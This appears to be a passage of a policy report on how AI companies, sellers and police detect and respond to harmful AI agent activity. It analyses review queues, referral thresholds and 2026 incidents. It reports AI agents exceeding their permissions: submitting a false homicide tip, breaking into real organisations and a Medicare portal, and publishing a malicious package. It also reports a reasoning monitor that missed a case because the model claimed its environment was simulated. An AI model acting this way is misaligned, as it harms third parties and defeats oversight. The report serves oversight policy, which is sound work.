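| Public code and leaked keys | High | Medium | High for cyberattacks |
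| AI incident databases | High | Medium | Some, mainly for later victims |
| Security standards of software vendors | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Statistical patterns in an agent's infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Some, for linking related attacks |
| Odd sequences of decisions | Medium | Medium | Low without the agent log |
| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low | High for cyberattacks |

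Public transcripts are the best-rated trace, but they are among those that carry over worst to cases like the harasser's. They help reveal loss of control because users who see an AI behave strangely often post about it. Bollinger and colleagues cite a project at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour in more than 183,000 shared transcripts. The harasser has no such reason to post, because his agent did exactly what he wanted.

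The interviewees had the most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few companies that run frontier models, because an agent has to contact one of them each time it uses such a model to reason. This traffic would show that an agent on someone's own computer was using a hosted model. But software developers send the same kind of traffic all day, so only an unusual volume or timing would stand out. Independent researchers can't monitor strangers' connections, so this is a signal for employers and network operators. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a fully local agent leaves almost no externally visible traces.

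Pace has a low rating because people can easily mimic constant rapid activity with ordinary software, which makes it poor evidence that an AI is acting without a human. It can still help detect an attack, as it did when Anthropic detected GTG-1002 because the group sustained several requests per second. A company whose network is under attack has reason to respond to rapid probing whether a person, a script or an agent is behind it.

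Bollinger and colleagues call their ratings exploratory because there was no confirmed loss of control to test them against. They also conclude that open sources alone can't detect such an event in real time. Public traces are therefore more useful for noticing trends or warning the next victim than for stopping a 40-minute run.

### Information arrives in seconds, materials do not

An agent can find a text in seconds, but somebody still has to make, sell and deliver a regulated chemical or a piece of synthetic DNA.

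Suppose a person planning an attack needs 14 days for research, 5 for delivery and 3 for preparation (these numbers are invented). If an agent cuts the research to an hour, the plan shrinks from 22 days to about 8, but the order still comes 8 days before the harm. A seller who reports it within 24 hours leaves police about a week.

The seller used to be one of the later parties with a chance to notice warning signs, and now it may be the first. Police who receive its report will have fewer odd conversations, saved files or weeks of searches to compare it with, so they may be unable to confirm suspicions about an order that they could once have checked against other evidence.

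The seller may also find the order harder to judge. Two of the five warning signs in the EU's explosives regulation are that a customer seems unclear about the intended use or unfamiliar with it. A shop assistant can notice hesitation, which does not show in an order that an agent has filled in. Online shopping had already weakened these two signs. The seller can still see the other three when an agent places the order, namely an unusual quantity, missing proof of identity and an unusual method of payment.

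The European Commission's review of the regulation could sensibly cover purchases by agents, because the current text relies on sellers being able to observe how customers behave.

DNA screening depends less on how the customer behaves. Software compares the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and the result is the same whether a scientist or an agent placed the order. But screening does not cover every order. The US policy of November 5, 2026 takes effect in stages until October 2027 and binds only federally funded researchers, so a privately funded buyer can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. A laboratory with a benchtop synthesis machine can also make new sequences without ordering each one, so the sale of the machine becomes the main opportunity for an outside check unless the machine itself screens what it makes.

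### Does an agent's purchase identify a person?

In the EU, a member of the public who wants to buy restricted explosives precursors needs a licence and proof of identity, where the country allows such sales at all. A business has to provide proof of identity for an individual entitled to represent it. An agent can fill in the form, but it can't be the licence holder or the representative, so these checks should still work if the seller carries them out.

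Repeat business orders are a weaker point because the regulation lets a seller rely on a check from the past year if the new order does not differ significantly from earlier ones. The representative who proved their identity in January may know nothing about an order that the company's agent places in June. The seller can still name the responsible company, but the company needs an agent log to find out which employee, if any, gave the instruction. If the log's approval field is "none requested", there may be no individual who decided to buy the goods.

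DNA suppliers can use customer screening to confirm that a university is genuine and that its biology department has a plausible use for a sequence. When an order comes through an institutional account, however, screening does not show which of 40 people in a laboratory asked an agent to place it, unless the supplier or the university requires a named person to approve each order.

For goods that need no licence, the seller may have only a payment and a delivery address to identify the buyer. Those normally lead to somebody, but a stolen card or hijacked shopping account leads first to another victim, as stolen model keys do. The delivery address is often the better lead, because someone has to be able to collect the parcel there. An agent identifier could add the name of the agent firm, which might have a record of the buyer's instruction. If the buyer ran the model at home, no firm has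 that record, and investigators would have to rely on the seller's records and the parcel.

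## From a flag to an intervention in time

A chemical seller in the European Union who judges an order suspicious must report it within 24 hours. An AI company whose monitor flags an agent's run has more options. It can stop the agent, ask a person to review the run, close the account, warn whoever may be harmed or call the police. In the search for Dana, the post comes 48 minutes after the visit to the running club's page, so only the fastest of these responses would help, unless the harasser waits before posting.

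| Response | Who decides | Speed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block or pause | Software, under the AI provider's or deployer's rules | Can come before the flagged action | Legitimate work stops |
| Human review | Staff at the provider or the customer | Depends on the queue | A reviewer dismisses a real case, or reads an innocent person's private material |
| Closing the account | Usually the provider | Immediate, once somebody decides | An innocent customer loses access, perhaps mid-project |
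| Notice to the customer or victim | Whoever holds the flag | From 3 days to at least 29 in the accidents described below | Needless alarm, or a warning to the wrongdoer |
| Referral to the police | The provider or the customer | Depends on the threshold for reporting | Police investigate an innocent person, or never hear of a dangerous one |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automatic block built for the company's own cybersecurity tests. A classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If so, the system blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action before it runs keeps q, the chance that the response comes before the harm in the earlier model of P(stop), close to 1. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic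 monitored some high-risk tests in real time but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Human review is slower, and a small shortage of staff can make it much slower. If monitors raise 3,000 flags a day and each takes ten minutes to judge, reviewing them takes 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A team of 50 would judge 2,400 flags a day and fall 600 further behind each day. After two weeks, a new flag would wait three and a half days. Reviewing the most serious flags first would help, provided the software ranks them correctly.

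Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faults in its training environments, the practice tasks its models learn from. By spring 2026 these faults were appearing faster than people could deal with them, and human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives. Those flags concerned badly designed tasks rather than dangerous users, but a reviewer of user accounts also sees mostly false alarms and could easily make the same mistake.

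### When an agent should wait for a check

Checking every action would be expensive. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that poorly tuned alerts can overwhelm the people who receive them. It proposes three criteria for deciding which agents need the strongest checks.

The first factor is the stakes, or how serious a failure would be. Handling financial data or altering critical software is high-stakes, while scheduling a meeting is not. The second is reversibility. Nobody can reliably undo a payment, a deletion or a sent message, but a mistake in an isolated test environment does little lasting damage. The third is what the agent's design allows it to do, which the report calls its affordances. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in more ways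 than one that follows a fixed procedure.

A simple calculation combines the first two criteria. An action should wait if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the check would catch it, L is the loss that would remain after any correction, and c is the cost of checking and waiting. Suppose an agent is about to pay $20,000 to a new supplier, one such payment in 1,000 is a mistake, and a check catches 80 percent of mistakes. The check saves $16 on average, so it is worthwhile if it costs $5. If the agent is drafting a staff biography that somebody could correct for $10, the same check saves less than a cent.

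Partnership on AI was mainly concerned with agents that fail to do what their users want, and the criteria fit misuse less well. Opening the running club's page changes nothing, so it looks reversible and low-stakes, and the harasser, not the agent, posts the dossier. The agent firm's last chance to intervene is when the agent delivers the summary, because nobody can make the harasser forget what he has read. So a firm that wants to protect people like Dana has to treat delivering some answers as an irreversible action.

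It also matters who gives the approval. Many agents ask their users to confirm an important step. This protects users from the agent's mistakes, but it wouldn't stop the harasser, who would click "yes".

### A false homicide tip in Philadelphia

In three cases from 2026, companies held records of harmful actions by their own agents for weeks or months before anyone outside was warned. All three were accidents, so they show how quickly companies detected and reported what their agents had done, but not how well companies detect malicious users, who may behave differently.

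Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the website gave no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty.

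- **July 18:** The model submits the tip at 11:27 p.m.
- **September 28:** Anthropic discovers it and shuts down the automated test.
- **October 7:** Anthropic notifies the police, by the department's account. Anthropic gives the date as October 8, when the two sides met.
- **October 9:** Anthropic publishes its report.

The tip did little damage because the police system flagged it as spam and it never reached the centre that vets tips, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) notes that officials did not explain the spam flag, so we can't tell whether the filter would stop a similar message. The department had the tip for 81 days without knowing that an AI model had written it, and called the delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable".

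All three of Partnership on AI's criteria favoured a check. A false statement to police about a killing is serious, a sent message is hard to take back, and the agent was free to devise its own tasks on unfamiliar pages. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, sign in to sites, open accounts, give out personal details or send anything destructive. But ABC News quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions." A rule requiring review of every form before submission would have covered this case, even if nobody had foreseen a page about a murder.

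According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases in its report in the company's own tests. That is weak evidence, because Anthropic already knew what the tools had to catch. The company has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring is reliable.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

Anthropic made its first large search of its old records in response to a disclosure by OpenAI, whose models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic looked for similar behaviour in tests where its own models had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models had attacked real organisations.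 The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

- **April:** The earliest of the three incidents takes place.
- **July 21:** OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in.
- **July 23:** Anthropic begins its review and stops all its cybersecurity evaluations.
- **July 24:** It has identified all three incidents.
- **July 27:** It notifies its testing partner and contacts the three organisations.
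- **July 30:** It publishes its findings.
- **August:** It finds a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. They contain a fourth incident, from January.
- **September 9:** It publishes the results of a much larger search.

Anthropic took about a day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months because nobody had looked for them. US Representative Casar's office made the same complaint in a letter to the company, pointing out that the review began two days after OpenAI's announcement. Neither of the two victim organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had detected the intrusion.

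Anthropic reported in September that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Even a fairly slow human reviewer could therefore have stopped one partway through. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Fortune (2026) that the apparent lack of such monitoring was concerning.

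A lot of harm can occur even when an automatic defence works fairly quickly. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and the model had used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.

The larger search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, about 2 percent, with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Such a search is useful for learning what went wrong, but it comes far too late to interrupt a run.

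Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught them reliably. Separate monitors that read a model's reasoning after the run missed the PyPI case because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. A human reviewer who relies on an agent's explanation could make the same mistake, so reviewers also need the record of what the agent did.

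### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

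- **June 19:** The agent enters the portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **August 12:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after a retrospective review of its records.
- **September 10:** At 2:42 a.m., OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- **September 11:** The agency's security team reads the email at 2:12 p.m.
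- **September 14:** After the weekend, the team begins to check whether the flaw is real.
- **September 15:** It confirms the flaw.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister dated the access to June 18, probably because it was still June 18 in the United States. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

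Most of the delay was at OpenAI, which took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. But the notice also moved slowly after it arrived. OpenAI sent it to an address for public reports of security problems, and it sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that the agency checked once a day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Agreeing on a direct contact beforehand could have saved several of those days with very little effort.

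| Case | From the action to its discovery | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Up to about three months | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |

These discovery times also show a weakness of short retention periods. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule for customers' data, an unflagged record as old as the Philadelphia or Medicare one would probably have been deleted before anyone looked for it. The companies could investigate because they had kept records of their own tests longer.

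### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Human misuse raises a different problem, because a company may detect a worrying user in time and still decide not to tell anyone. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier, in June 2025.

OpenAI said its automated tools and human investigators had identified the account for misuse connected with violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that about a dozen employees discussed what to do, some of whom wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI considered a referral but decided that the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after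 the shooting.

In this case, the software raised a flag, people reviewed it, and OpenAI closed the account, all months before the attack. But the ban did not warn anyone in Tumbler Ridge, and it did not reliably end the attacker's access to ChatGPT, because OpenAI later found a second account.

We can't know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns that they later returned. An officer who received a report from OpenAI could have considered it alongside that history, which OpenAI did not have. But the police already knew a good deal about the household, and one more report might not have changed what they did.

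In late February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a report. Specialists in mental health and behaviour would help judge difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The company said it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 if the new criteria had been in place.

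The Canadian government first put political pressure on OpenAI to change its procedures. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, summoned the company's representatives to Ottawa. OpenAI promised changes, but other AI providers could keep a higher threshold.

### How serious must a threat be before a company calls the police?

The word "imminent" was the main difficulty in the old rule. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so it was not imminent in any ordinary sense. A company that waits until an attack is imminent will report mostly when little time is left. This makes sense if the police can only send a car, but it wastes the main advantage of an early signal, which is time for somebody to make inquiries.

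European chemical sellers, by contrast, must report a suspicious buyer even if they don't know when an attack might happen. But an attempt to buy a restricted chemical is usually stronger evidence than a conversation. Many people write about violence because they are working on a novel, are angry, or have frightening thoughts they will never act on.

The case against earlier referrals is that they can harm users. OpenAI has said it weighs users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause against the risk of violence. A visit can go badly when someone is already in a mental health crisis. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop describing their thoughts to it, and some will have nobody else to tell. Since serious violence is rare, most additional reports would concern people who were never going to hurt anyone.

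Suppose a lower threshold adds 2,000 referrals a year in one country, and each takes five hours of police time. That is 10,000 hours, or the work of about six full-time officers. If the referrals prevent five attacks a year, most people would probably accept that burden, though 1,995 users would have had their private conversations passed to the police for nothing. If they prevent one attack in ten years, we would have to weigh preventing it against almost 20,000 needless referrals. We would need to know how often referred users turn out to be dangerous before choosing a threshold with any confidence.

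The argument for dropping the requirement that a threat be imminent is stronger than the one for accepting weaker evidence of intent. A user who has described a credible plan is dangerous whether the planned date is tomorrow or next spring. A specialist police unit could check a report about that user against firearms records and earlier police visits, and close many cases without visiting anyone. The unit would still hold sensitive material about innocent people, so it would need strict limits on how long it keeps the reports and who else may use them.

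### When the customer receives the flag

Under customer-held monitoring, the business that uses the model often chooses between these responses. Help Net Security points out that a regulated firm that adopts Anthropic's newer safeguards also has to staff the alert queue. Large banks already have security teams who can do this, but a start-up that sells a research agent may have one engineer who reads alerts when there is time.

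Even a well-resourced recipient can be slow. In the Medicare case, five days passed between OpenAI's email and confirmation of the flaw, although Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock. A flag sent through security software the customer already uses should move faster than an email to a public inbox, but somebody with the authority to stop the agent still has to be on duty.

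Deployers may also have reasons not to act. A deployer could lose a paying user by closing an account, and could attract bad publicity by calling the police. If the deployer itself is compiling dossiers on people like Dana, the flag goes to the wrongdoer, who has no reason to pass it on.

A deadline could help when customers are slow or understaffed. If nobody acknowledged a severe flag within an hour, for example, the provider's software could suspend the agent until somebody did. A false alarm at 3 a.m. might then halt a bank's legitimate work until morning, so the rule would suit agents whose next action is high-stakes and hard to reverse. It would not stop a dishonest customer, who could acknowledge the flag and let the agent continue.

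When a customer is dishonest, the provider needs some information of its own. OpenAI's design gives the company the category and severity of an alert, which may be enough to suspend an account. It is probably too little for a police referral, because an officer cannot judge a threat from a label such as "violence, high severity". The text needed to judge it is in the customer's storage, so the police would have to request it from the business they suspect.
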